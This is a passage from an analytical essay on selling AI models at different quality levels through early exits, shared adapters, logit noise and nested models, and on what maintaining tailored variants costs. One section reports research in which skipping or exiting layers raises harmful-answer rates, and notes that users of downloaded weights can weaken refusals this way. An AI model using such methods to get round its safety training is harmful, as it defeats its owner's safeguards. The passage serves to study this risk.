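Owners do sell API users another way to trade quality for speed. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and a reasoning-effort setting controls how much it writes. Some open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, also have this setting. At lower effort the model writes fewer tokens, though each one still passes through every layer. If a contract review takes 4,000 tokens of thinking at high effort and 1,000 at low, the thinking costs roughly a quarter as much at low effort. The firm chooses the setting in its request, and the owner gives up none of its powers. Researchers also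 use "early exit" for methods that cut a chain of reasoning short once the model seems confident.

### Safety training at the middle layers

Owners usually train and test a model's refusals with all its layers running. A user who stops the model early therefore gets a version that the owner may never have checked for safety.

The clearest evidence comes from models that skip some middle layers but still run later ones, which is not quite the same as stopping early. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) gave harmful requests to Llama 3 8B and two layer-skipping versions of it. The full model gave harmful answers to 8.33% of the requests, and the layer-skipping versions to 41.67% and 31.25%. When Li and Harris made the worse version run its skipped layers, its rate fell to 7.6%, so skipping caused most of the increase. They also found that signs of harmful intent were easy to detect by layer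 16, yet in a few cases skipping one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer. A model that exits at layer 16 might therefore answer a dangerous request even when signs of harmful intent are already detectable.

Li and Harris then trained a version to choose its layers with safety in mind. It used about 30% less computation than the full model on GSM8K, and its accuracy fell from 70.4% to 66.6%. Its rate of harmful answers was 30.21%, lower than either skipping model's but still more than three times the original's. On the harmful requests it used more computation than the full model because its answers were about twice as long.

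Most studies of true exits also found more harmful output. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) took early exits from the image encoders of three vision-language models, and harmful answers became more common in all three. In one of these models, extra safety training at the exit layers reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 50.6% to 10.5% on one test, but only from 62.7% to 42.4% on another. In *Who's asking?* (2024), human raters judged text decoded from early layers harmful more often than the normal output, though it was also less fluent. However, Najmuldeen and Mousavi found that shallow exits resisted one kind of automated attack better than the full model, by a wide margin in one model and a narrow one in the other.

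Shorter reasoning may carry a similar risk. Li and Harris tested two research systems that adjust how much a model reasons, and both gave harmful answers more often than their reference models. In one, the rate rose from 1.6% to 21.3%. Neither system is an effort setting that an owner sells, so the results are a reason to test those settings at each level but little evidence of how safe they are now.

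Middle layers can also help an owner monitor a model. In *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), a detector for harmful behaviour by AI agents scored 80.9 out of 100 when it read layer 22 of a 36-layer model and 79.0 when it read the last layer. Such a detector can stop at layer 22 and skip more than a third of the layers.

An owner that adds exits to a hosted model can test each one and remove any that weakens refusals. It can't do this when a user adds exits to downloaded weights. The user could weaken the safeguards by accident, without changing any of the original weights.

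## The cost of maintaining many tailored variants

Wang and colleagues' third premise is that maintaining many tailored variants costs too much. Maintaining a variant means storing it, running it when its customer sends a request, testing it, and updating it when the underlying model changes. Who pays for each of these depends mostly on whose machines the variant runs on.

| Cost | Owner hosts the variant | User runs an open-weight model |
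|---|---|---|
| Storage | Owner | User |
| Serving | Owner, who passes it on in the price | User, who needs hardware for the whole base model even to run one adapter |
| Testing | User for quality, owner for safety | User for both |
| Updating | User, by a date the owner sets | User, whenever it likes, or never |

### Storage

A model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes to store at two bytes per weight. An owner who keeps a full copy for each of 100 customers needs 1.6 terabytes. If the owner instead keeps one base model and gives each customer an adapter with 1% as many weights, each adapter takes 160 megabytes. The 100 adapters take 16 gigabytes and the base model takes another 16, for a total of 32 gigabytes, one-fiftieth of what the full copies need.

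An adapter about 1% of the model's size is realistic. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a study of personal adapters on phones, added 17.4 million weights to a model with 1.7 billion. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which proposes putting several access levels into one set of weights, calculates that a 1% adapter for a 100-billion-weight model takes about 2 gigabytes.

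Storage costs alone therefore no longer support the premise, and they were never its strongest support, since a single ordinary disk drive can hold 1.6 terabytes. The exception is a variant like Thomson, for which Thomson Reuters changed all the weights of a 397-billion-weight model. A hundred such variants would take about 79 terabytes, but an organisation that can spend $40 million on a model can afford that much storage.

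### Running many adapters on one base model

Memory is a tighter limit than disk space because a chip works efficiently only with weights in its own fast memory. The RTX A6000, a graphics card common in this research, has 48 gigabytes. It could hold two full copies of the 8-billion-weight model with room left for computation, so keeping 100 copies ready would take 50 cards. The base model and all 100 adapters would fit on one card with 16 gigabytes to spare, though heavy traffic would still require more cards. The owner could instead load each full copy only when its customer sends a request, but the customer would then have to wait for 16 gigabytes to load.

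Sharing works because a LoRA adapter only adds a correction $BA$ to a weight matrix $W$. For an incoming signal $x$, the layer computes

$$(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)$$

and the server can keep the two terms apart. It collects requests from different customers into one batch and computes $Wx$ for all of them together. It then computes $B(Ax)$ for each request with that customer's own adapter, and adds the result. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes this as the approach of many recent systems.

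Most of the saving comes from reading less memory. Suppose 16 customers each want one more token. The server reads the 16-gigabyte base model once, plus 16 adapters totalling about 2.6 gigabytes. If each customer had a separate full copy, the server would read 256 gigabytes, nearly fourteen times as much. Grouping only requests that use the same adapter would save much less, because such requests are relatively rare in practice (*EdgeLoRA*, 2025).

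Punica, a research system from 2023, was an early example of serving many specialised adapters on one shared model. The practice had become fairly ordinary by 2026, when *LLMs in Cloud*, a review of cloud services, described companies that run thousands of adapters this way.

*Scute* (2026) served 1,024 customers from a single RTX A6000 at a total of 932 tokens a second, or about 79,000 tokens a day for each customer if the card ran nonstop. However, the adapters in this test were much smaller than LoRA adapters. In one of the two types, VeRA, all customers share a pair of matrices, and each has only a few short lists of numbers of its own, which take up a few megabytes. A standard server, which first had to convert these adapters into LoRA adapters, produced 464 tokens a second. An owner whose customers already use LoRA would not get this doubling in speed, and a few megabytes may not be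 enough to hold what a law firm wants to teach the model.

The comparison also shows that adapters can take up significant memory when they are large and numerous. The LoRA conversions took 0.34 gigabytes each, because they needed a rank of 64 to stay accurate. The standard server kept 48 of them in memory, which together take as much room as a full copy of an 8-billion-weight model. All 1,024 would need about 350 gigabytes, more than seven of these cards can hold.

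The main objection to the claim that adapters have solved the serving problem is that they compete for memory with the keys and values the server stores for every token. *InfiniLoRA* adds that the length of an answer can't be predicted, so it is unclear when an adapter's space will become free. Loading and unloading adapters of different sizes can also leave gaps in memory too small to use. *LLMs in Cloud* describes a system that tries to avoid this by predicting which adapters customers will want next. Requests with large adapters also slow down others in the same batch.

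*Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) calls the resulting loss of performance "severe". Its system, LoRAServe, moves adapters between machines according to their size and popularity. At best, it doubled throughput, halved the number of chips needed and cut the wait for the first token to a ninth. This implies that ordinary placement was wasting up to half the chips. That would matter a great deal to a provider with a large bill, but it is a factor of two, compared with a factor of fifty in the memory calculation for separate copies.

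The savings from sharing a base model go to whoever serves many customers at once. A law firm that runs an open-weight model on its own servers pays to run the whole base model even if it serves only one adapter. It could add adapters for its tax and employment departments at little extra cost, but it would need many more to match a hosting company's savings.

### Testing each variant

Testing cannot be shared in the same way, because a good result for one customer's adapter is little evidence about another's. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, a guide for developers who adapt the language model on Apple's devices, tells them to build a custom evaluation for each adapter and run it for every version of the model. It asks them to check safety as well as quality, so Apple left adapter testing to the developers.

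Suppose the law firm has a lawyer check 100 sample reviews after each change to the base model, at ten minutes a review and $200 an hour. Each round costs about $3,300. If 100 of the owner's customers do this, each change costs them about $330,000 in total. These numbers are only illustrative, but the total cost grows with the number of variants times the number of updates, and the customers pay all of it.

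Many organisations have no test set to reuse. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) with real users. Fifteen teams had no benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. Two teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling examples. Another found a standard test infeasible because each client had different tools and wording.

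The owner's share of the maintenance work is mainly safety testing. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, so testing the base model is not enough to show that 100 variants of it are safe. The owner can't leave this part of testing to its customers, so its ability to keep control over how they adapt the model depends a good deal on how far it can automate the checks.

### When the base model changes

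Tailored variants are harder to maintain when the base model is updated. An adapter corrects one particular set of weights and depends on the signals those weights produce. If the new model has different layers, the adapter will not load. If only the weights have changed, it will load but may correct the wrong things. Usually, as *Cross-LoRA* (2025) states, adapters must "either be retrained or discarded" when their base model is replaced.

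Having many tailored variants makes it harder for an owner to correct its model. Repairing a safeguard by changing the base weights also changes the model that all its customers' adapters depend on. The owner can either keep running the unrepaired version for those customers or make them retrain and retest their adapters. If 100 variants share one base, a single repair requires 100 checks to confirm that every variant still works.

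In April 2026, OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and two older models for removal on October 23, according to its *Deprecations*. By November, they were no longer on its list of upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI recommended newer base models as replacements, so customers would lose their tailoring unless they could recreate it another way.

The replacements do not last long either. OpenAI suggested that customers with variants of GPT-4.1 nano move to GPT-5.4 nano. On October 1, three weeks before those variants were due to shut down, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4 nano would shut down on April 1, 2027. A customer who moved on the last day would have to move again in just over five months. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to avoid the update by paying for dedicated capacity, which would let them keep a model after its shutdown date.

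Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, keeps variants running longer than OpenAI does. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, says that fine-tuned versions of both models will run until March 31, 2027, and that existing customers can keep training new ones until at least the end of September 2026. Microsoft retires variants in two phases, first ending training and later ending use. Its schedule keeps fine-tuned GPT-4.1 running until October 14, 2027, nine months after OpenAI ends its own service for the same model.

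That gap suggests that the removal dates are largely commercial decisions. Running an old model costs money, but a company can choose to keep it running if enough paying customers use it. When Microsoft announced an earlier extension, it acknowledged that some customers lacked the capacity to retrain and evaluate in the few months left before GPT-4o's retirement. An extension gives customers more time, but they still have the same amount of work to do.

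Apple had the strictest rule. Each version of its training toolkit matched a range of operating system versions, and a developer whose users were spread across several ranges needed a separate adapter for each. Chen, Ni and colleagues count at least three changes to the model on Apple's devices in roughly the year to June 2026, so a developer who kept up would have retrained about three times. Apple warned that adapters have "steep requirements to train (and re-train for OS updates)" and advised trying prompts first.

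Apple has now abandoned the arrangement. The last toolkit does not work with version 27 of its operating systems. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer who asked for a new one got the reply "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27". A reply in another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, pointed developers to a different framework, Core AI. Neither reply includes a reason, so it is unclear whether the burden of retraining played a part. Developers who had built apps around adapters lost that work.

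### Carrying an adapter to a new base

Researchers have tried to spare users this loss. The approach that takes the least compute converts the old adapter's weights to fit the new model. *Cross-LoRA* does this without training or data by aligning the two models' weight matrices. Chen, Ni and colleagues tried a similar published method, LoRASuite, when moving from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini. The converted adapter got 8.9% of answers right, while the new model with no adapter got 26.3%. This result counts against moving weights between generations, though it may somewhat understate LoRASuite's performance, because the released code did not support these models and the researchers had to write their own version.

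Their own system, Heirloom, copies the behaviour and leaves the weights behind. The test task was to tag films as a particular user would, choosing from 15 tags. Heirloom works in three steps:

1. The phone runs the old model with the user's adapter on film descriptions the user has tagged before. It records the probability the model gives each tag, but it does not need the tags that the user chose.
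2. It unloads the old model and loads the new one, since the two may not fit in memory together.
3. It trains a new adapter until the new model gives roughly the same probabilities.

Training one model to imitate another is called distillation. Only the 15 tag probabilities pass between the models here, so it does not matter that they divide text into different tokens. Chen, Ni and colleagues tested 19 users on three upgrades, with these average accuracies in per cent:

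| Method | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model with the user's adapter | 54.3 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| New model with a general tagging adapter | 38.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| New adapter retrained on the user's own tags | 56.7 | 61.2 | 57.2 |
| Heirloom, with the user's past films but no tags | 56.2 | 59.5 | 56.7 |
| Heirloom, with public film descriptions only | 53.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 |

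Distillation preserved essentially all of the old accuracy when the user's films were still on the phone, and most of that accuracy when there were none. On one phone, moving to the 4-billion-weight model took 38 minutes and used a fifth of the battery.

Many answers changed in ways the averages don't show. After a move with Heirloom, the new models got 13 to 15% of the previously correct tags wrong, and made up for it by getting others right. When every user's model was retrained with the same recipe, the figure was 15 to 21%. Some of this is random, because training twice with the same settings can shift a user's accuracy by two or three points. But a law firm that wants its reviewer to behave the same way next spring would care about these reversals, and would have to read reviews to find them.

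Choosing one of 15 tags is also much simpler than reviewing a contract. When the task was writing headlines in a user's style, distillation largely preserved the old model's score, but retraining on the user's own headlines did better. On this evidence, a firm that has kept its past reviews should probably retrain on them.

An update within one generation is easier, but it can still reduce accuracy. Chen, Ni and colleagues copied adapters unchanged from Qwen3-4B to a later release with the same layers. The adapters loaded, but accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%, and 18 of the 19 users were worse off. Heirloom reached 58.1% and retraining 58.3%.

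*ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster way to retrain after such updates. The method starts from a weighted mix of the old adapter and the change in the base model, and tries 20 pairs of weights on a small set of examples to find a good one. On a test of sorting newsgroup posts by topic, adding the two at full strength gave 35.6% accuracy, while 0.6 times the base change plus 1.9 times the old adapter gave 77.2%. Training then keeps the adapter close to this starting point before letting it change more freely.

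Xu and colleagues report their largest speed-up on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where their method reached 91% accuracy in 8 hours, compared with 71 hours for training from scratch. Across six tasks, its final accuracy averaged 89.9%, compared with 88.8% from scratch. However, they simulated updates to the base model by training it further with an adapter. On the real Qwen release, Chen, Ni and colleagues found that retraining from the old adapter gave slightly worse results than retraining from a general tagging adapter. The old adapter's weights may help only when the base model has changed fairly little.

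Updating a variant costs less in computing than in checking that it still works. Xu and colleagues give the example of a provider with 2,000 adapters, each needing 4 hours on one chip, or 8,000 chip-hours per update. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $16,000, or $8 an adapter. Even the 71-hour job would cost $142 at that rate. In the earlier example, the lawyer's check of the updated variant comes to $3,300.

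All these methods also require the owner's cooperation. Distillation needs the old variant to be running, or a record of its answers from before the shutdown. Someone must also be able to fine-tune the new model. OpenAI is ending new fine-tuning jobs, so better transfer methods would not solve the problem for its customers. Users of an open-weight model can avoid the update by keeping the old base indefinitely, but they also keep any faults the owner has since repaired.

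### What working teams choose

There is some evidence that the cost of updating affects whether organisations tune their models. In 14 of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied, the team used models without tuning the weights. Five teams fine-tuned on examples, three of them only for certain large clients, and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. Teams told the interviewers that tuning takes substantial work and is "brittle to model upgrades", with costly retraining when versions change. But two teams said they didn't tune because existing models already did what they needed.

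Twenty cases are too few to establish how common this is. Even in a random sample, 14 out of 20 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about half to 85%. This sample was not random. The interviewers began with teams in their professional network and worked outwards, most of the teams were in the Americas, and participation depended on company policy. The interviews covered only agents and took place between April and November 2025, which is a long time ago in this field. Pan and colleagues present their findings as qualitative evidence about how teams make decisions, and caution against treating them as fixed estimates of prevalence. The teams' reasons are more useful here than the percentage.

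These teams still had trouble with upgrades even though they avoided fine-tuning, because their prompts, tests and surrounding software depended on how a particular model behaved, and a newer model could break them. Some therefore ran old models alongside new ones, so they still had several versions to maintain, though none had tailored weights. Settings that adjust a model's logits would also need checking after an upgrade, because the new model would give the same words different raw scores.

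## Adjusting one model's outputs instead of keeping many versions

AIM (AI Modulator), a model modulation method by Wang and colleagues, inserts a control function between the last layer and softmax to change the logits in one of two ways. Utility modulation lets an owner lower output quality, and focus modulation lets a user favour some outputs over others.

### Lowering quality with noise

Utility modulation adds a random number to every logit:

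$$z_i' = z_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise drawn separately for each logit from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. The standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the typical size of the noise, so the owner lowers quality by raising $\sigma$.

Suppose "shall" has a logit of 2, "must" has 1 and every other word is far behind. "Shall" keeps its lead 76% of the time with $\sigma = 1$ and 56% of the time with $\sigma = 5$.

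Wang and colleagues tried this on published models without retraining them. The scores are percentages of correct predictions, except for SegFormer's, which measures how well the regions it predicts overlap the true ones.

| Model and test | No noise | Moderate noise | Heaviest noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 (images in 10 classes) | 94.37 | 72.08 ($\sigma$ = 5) | 20.00 |
| ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 (images in 100 classes) | 72.62 | 43.62 ($\sigma$ = 5) | 4.59 |
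| SegFormer-B2 on ADE20K (a label for every pixel) | 46.20 | 31.42 ($\sigma$ = 3) | 1.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.74 | 59.36 ($\sigma$ = 1.6) | 2.12 |

Quality fell gradually in all four cases, and fastest in the middle of the range, where the noise is about as large as the gaps between logits. An owner could therefore choose almost any level of quality between full quality and guessing. The right $\sigma$ depends on the model, since noise of 1.6 lowered Llama's score by about as many points as noise of 5 lowered ResNet's on CIFAR-10.

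A free tier works as an advertisement only if its text is readable. Wang and colleagues report that Llama's noisy answers stayed grammatical and coherent but became wordy. Their evidence is a handful of sample answers. In one, a girl brings $50 to a fair, spends half on food and $10 on rides, and the model is asked how much is left. Without noise, the model answers in a few sentences. With $\sigma = 2.2$, its answer rambles and states several wrong totals before reaching the right one, $15. In another sample, the noisy model misreads "two times older" and gives an age of 12 instead of 8.

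The wordiness costs the owner money. AIM runs the whole model before it degrades the output, so each token takes as much computing on the free tier as on the paid one, and the free answers may be longer. Exiting the model early also lowers quality, but it saves computing.

### What the theorem proves

Wang and colleagues support the method with a formula for the probability that noise leaves all the logits in their original order. If $\Delta_i$ is the gap between one logit and the next one up, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$, their first theorem is

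$$\Pr(\text{order unchanged}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n-1} \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta_i}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Each term is the correct probability that one neighbouring pair keeps its order. Multiplying the terms is valid only if the comparisons are independent, and the proof's argument for this is that the noise values are independent. But neighbouring comparisons share a noise value. If the middle of three logits gets a high noise value, it is more likely to stay above the lowest and also more likely to overtake the highest.

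The error appears with just three equal logits. Every gap is zero, so each term is 1/2 and the formula gives 1/4. By symmetry, the noise produces all six orders equally often, so the true probability is 1/6. With ten equal logits, the formula gives 1 in 512, while the true probability is 1 in 3,628,800. For three or more logits, the formula always overstates the probability that the order survives.

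The second theorem differentiates this product to find how quickly the order breaks down as noise increases, so it contains the same mistake. Its qualitative conclusion, that more noise always makes the original order less likely, is still correct.

Even if the formula were correct, it would be of limited use to an owner, because accuracy depends mostly on which token has the highest logit. Suppose the logits are 10, 1 and 0.9, and the noise has $\sigma = 1$. The two lower ones swap places 47% of the time, but the top one almost always stays on top, so the answer doesn't change. Llama chooses among roughly 128,000 tokens, so any noticeable noise will almost certainly reorder some of them.

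An owner needs to know the probability that the highest logit stays highest after noise is added. With two logits, a single term of the formula gives this probability. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains that with more than two, there is no closed formula for Gaussian noise, because it would require integrating over the maximum of all the competing noisy scores. The owner therefore has to measure accuracy at each noise level, as Wang and colleagues did. Their experiments do not depend on the theorem, but the theorem does not support their claim that owners can set quality precisely from the noise level.

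### A setting that already exists

Most language model services already have a setting, temperature, that works in nearly the same way. It divides every logit before softmax, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable.

*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) explains that drawing a token at random from the softmax probabilities is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to every logit and choosing the token with the highest total. Making the noise larger is equivalent to raising the temperature. Ordinary sampling is therefore a form of utility modulation that uses Gumbel noise instead of Gaussian noise. At a temperature of 1.25, the Gumbel noise has a standard deviation of about 1.6, the same as the moderate noise in the Llama test.

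Wang and colleagues distinguish AIM from temperature because temperature preserves the order of the logits. Preserving the order protects quality only if the model always picks the token with the highest logit. Deployed models usually sample tokens at random, so they make more mistakes at high temperatures. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) raised the temperature of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.7 to 1.3, and its accuracy on 50 GSM8K problems fell by 30 points.

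The two methods may fail differently. In La Rosa's tests, most of the lost accuracy came from answers that degenerated into nonsense until they hit the length limit, whereas AIM's samples stayed readable. This is probably because Gumbel noise produces more extreme values than Gaussian noise. Among 128,000 draws with a standard deviation of 1.6, the largest would typically be about 15 for Gumbel noise and 7 for Gaussian, so Gumbel noise more often gives an absurd token the highest score. That would be an advantage for AIM, but Wang and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

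The temperature results also suggest that an owner might have to recalibrate whenever it retrains its model. Of the thirteen open-weight models La Rosa tested, six lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, and the other seven lost at most 10. Hermes-3, which other developers trained from the same base as Llama-3.1-8B, lost half as much as Llama did. If Gaussian noise behaves similarly, the same "basic" setting could give a much better or worse product after retraining.

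### Who the noise binds

The noise is a step in the program that runs the model, so it restricts users only when the owner runs the model for them. Anyone who has the weights can delete the step and get full quality. Wang and colleagues suggest using modulation on users' own devices as well, but there the owner would need further protection, such as a usage lock.

Users of a hosted service may be able to average out the noise. Gaussian noise has the same distribution for every option, so in a classification task the option with the highest original logit is still the most likely to win. A user who submits the same image many times and takes the most common answer will eventually recover the full model's answer. In the example with a gap of 1 and $\sigma = 1$, one query returns the original answer 76% of the time, and a majority vote over nine queries returns it 96% of the time.

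Tao acknowledges a related risk that users could combine outputs from cheaper tiers to approximate the full model. An owner could reuse the same noise for repeated inputs, but a user could get new noise by cropping the image by a pixel. Limiting the number of free queries is probably a better defence. Combining outputs by voting is also harder for long texts such as contract reviews, since no two will match word for word.

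Wang and colleagues did not test whether noise weakens a model's safeguards. Noise disturbs the first word of a refusal as easily as any other word, so an owner should test refusals at every quality level it sells.

### Why an owner would sell a worse product

Computing a good answer and then damaging it is similar to what companies have done with other products for decades. *Damaged goods* (University of Groningen, 2017) recounts how IBM introduced a cheaper laser printer in 1990 that was 50% slower. *PC Magazine* found that it was the faster printer with a few extra chips to slow it down.

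In *Damaged Goods*, Deneckere and McAfee (1996) analysed this practice as a way to charge customers different prices, and found that it can leave some people better off and nobody worse off. In *Pricing Damaged Goods*, McAfee later worked out when it is profitable for a company with market power. It is not profitable if every customer values the damaged product at the same fraction of the full product's value.

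Suppose a law firm would pay $100 for a model and a student would pay $40. With a single price, the owner earns the most by charging $100 and selling only to the firm. If the owner adds a noisy version worth half as much to each buyer, the student will pay $20 for it. The firm values that version at $50, so it would gain $30 by buying it at the student's price. To keep the firm from switching, the owner has to cut the full version's price to $70. The owner then earns $90 in total, which is less than the $100 it earned before.

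If the noisy version is worth $36 to the student but only $45 to the firm, the owner can charge $36 for it and $91 for the full version. The owner earns $127, the firm saves $9, and the student, who was previously priced out, gets a product.

Random errors could well have this effect, because a wrong liability cap hurts a law firm far more than a wrong homework answer hurts a student. But Wang and colleagues present no evidence about what customers would pay. An owner with close competitors also has less power to use errors this way, because the student can switch to a rival's undamaged model.

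### Aiming for a set quality

Tao's system, NNObfuscator, adds the same Gaussian noise and tries to let the owner choose a particular quality. It measures quality at several noise levels, fits a curve to the results, and uses the curve to find the noise needed for a target quality. The work comes from the same research group as AIM (Wang was Tao's mentor), so it develops AIM further but doesn't independently check it.

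For image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, Tao uses the curve

$$\text{quality}(\sigma) = a e^{-b\sigma} + c$$

in which $a$, $b$ and $c$ are numbers fitted to the measurements. The curve falls fastest at the start and then flattens. The measured quality of Tao's model behaved differently, as these scores out of 100 show:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Noise everywhere | Noise in important regions only |
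|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| 0.8 | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| 1.0 | 36.3 | 43.6 |
| 1.2 | 30.6 | 26.8 |
| 1.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

Quality hardly changed as the noise level rose to 0.8, then halved by 1.0. An owner that wanted a quality tier at 60 would have to set the noise between those two levels, where a small error greatly changes the quality the customer gets. SegFormer declined much more smoothly in the AIM experiments, so the problem may be specific to some models.

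The right-hand column comes from a variant that adds noise only to the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction, which it finds with a technique called Grad-CAM. The two columns are almost identical except at noise levels of 1.0 and 1.2, where they differ in opposite directions, so the table does not support Tao's conclusion that this variant does far more damage than adding noise everywhere. Tao's discussion also assigns the scores at 1.0 to a noise level of 0.8 and treats 36.3 as better than 43.6.

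Fitting the noise to each image worked better. With a target of 33.6, the fitted noise gave scores between 33.5 and 35.0 on four sample images, but the noise required ranged from 0.28 to 1.58. Computing these scores requires the correct label for every pixel, which an owner does not have for a customer's images. The owner would have to use one average setting, which would give some customers much worse results than others who pay the same price.

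### Favouring one class

Focus modulation moves chosen logits in one direction only:

$$z_i' = z_i \pm |\varepsilon|, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The user picks the plus sign to favour an output and the minus sign to suppress it. Wang and colleagues' third theorem gives the probability that a favoured logit still trails a rival that started ahead by a gap $d$:

$$\Pr(\text{still behind}) = 2\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

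With a gap of 1 and $\sigma = 1$, the higher logit stays ahead about 68% of the time, so the lower logit overtakes it about 32% of the time. The theorem is correct because only one of the two logits receives noise.

Focus modulation can also make a model's wording inconsistent. Suppose the law firm used it to prefer "must" over "shall", with logits of 1 for "must" and 2 for "shall", and the model always chose the word with the higher logit after the adjustment. Its contracts would say "must" about a third of the time and "shall" the rest, which is worse than using either word consistently. To get "must" 95% of the time, the firm would need a $\sigma$ of about 16. The average shift would then be about 13, enough to force "must" into sentences where it makes no sense. Adding a fixed 2 to the logit for "must" would put it ahead every time at this gap.

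Wang and colleagues mention fixed adjustments as an option but do not report comparing them with random ones. It is hard to see what the randomness adds here. In utility modulation, it causes the errors the owner wants, but a user who wants to favour pedestrians has no reason to favour them by a different amount on each run.

Wang and colleagues ran their focus experiments only on image segmentation, using SegFormer-B2, which assigns each pixel to one of 150 classes. They raised the noise on a favoured class in steps of 0.2 while checking that overall quality stayed stable. At $\sigma = 2.4$, pixel accuracy for "Person" rose from 91.24% to 96.20%. At $\sigma = 1$, accuracy rose from 75.90% to 83.43% for bicycles and from 42.22% to 53.13% for traffic lights, while the average overall score fell by 0.02 points.

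Pixel accuracy here is the share of true "Person" pixels that the model labels "Person". It excludes false detections, so a model that labelled every pixel "Person" would score 100%. The overall score, mean intersection over union, accounts for false detections. For each class, it divides the number of correctly labelled pixels by the number that either belong to the class or received its label, then averages the results across classes.

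That average covers 150 classes, so a large drop in one class barely changes it. If the score for "Person" fell by 3 points and nothing else changed, the average would fall by 0.02 points. Wang and colleagues allowed the overall score to fall by up to 0.5%. If that means half a percentage point, the favoured class alone could lose 75 points without exceeding the limit.

The reported results include neither false detections nor the overlap score for the favoured class. They show that the model finds more of the pedestrians, but it may also mistake more objects, such as mailboxes, for pedestrians, and a car that brakes for those may not be safer. A driver who prefers false alarms to missed pedestrians might still accept this trade. A fair test would measure how many false alarms come with each extra detection.

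### What shifting logits can teach

Users can favour only outputs that the model already scores. Focus modulation can make SegFormer more likely to predict "Person", but it cannot add a class the model hasn't learned. It also cannot teach a contract-review model that an uncapped indemnity matters more than a punctuation error.

A fixed shift is also the same in every context. Suppose the firm adds 2 to the logit for "must" everywhere, and the model is writing a clause meant to give the supplier a right to terminate. Before the shift, the logits are 2 for "may", 1 for "must" and far lower for everything else. The shift raises the logit for "must" to 3 and its probability to 73%, so the firm's style setting will probably turn the right to terminate into a duty.

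Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, measured how much a well-chosen fixed shift in the logits can achieve. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer practice problems, checked the answers, and estimated for each token whether using it made a correct answer more likely. They then added the same list of about 128,000 adjustments to the logits at every step. The user needs no access to the weights, and several commercial APIs already document a logit-bias setting.

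Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition math problems, rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. The adjustments mostly encouraged tidy layout, digits and a clear ending, and discouraged restating the question. They could not supply a missing step in the reasoning. Cohen and colleagues also used the method to shorten answers. The average length of Llama's answers fell from 941 tokens to 864, while a LoRA adapter trained for the same purpose cut it to 466.

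Shifting logits can teach more if the shift depends on the text so far. Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, trained a small language model on the user's own examples and ran it beside the large one. At each step they multiplied the two models' probabilities and rescaled the result:

$$p_i = \frac{b_i r_i}{\sum_j b_j r_j}$$

Here $b_i$ is the large model's probability for token $i$ and $r_i$ is the small model's. Multiplying the probabilities is equivalent to adding $\log r_i$ to the large model's logit, so this is still model modulation, with a new shift for every word.

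One test used Adidas product descriptions, which have a brand style to learn. BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original text, was 0.012 for Llama-3.1-8B alone, 0.018 with three examples in its prompt, and 0.061 with the small model's help. The small model scored 0.051 by itself, so Llama contributed little on this test. On a benchmark of restaurant descriptions, the combination scored 0.369, compared with 0.323 for Llama and 0.245 for the small model.

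A law firm could plausibly train a small model this way to capture some of its house style, without sending its past reviews to the owner. But the firm would have to retrain or at least retest the small model whenever the large one changes, so the maintenance problem remains on a smaller scale. The method also needs the large model's logits at every step. Hiranandani and colleagues urge owners to provide them, but doing so would make theft easier. The owner also could not inspect or correct the small model on the firm's machines.

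AIM lets an owner sell a hosted service at several price levels while repairing only one model, and it lets users choose which of the model's existing abilities to favor. It can replace variants that differ only in quality or emphasis, but a firm that has taught its variant something new still needs that variant.

### Several sizes in one set of weights

An owner that wants price levels can instead use a nested model, which also saves computing. A nested model is a large model that contains smaller working models, all sharing the same weights. *Building a Nested LADDER for LLM Unstructured Post-Training Pruning* (2026) traces the idea to Slimmable Networks in 2018, which let users adjust a network's width while it was running. Researchers have since extended the idea to language models.

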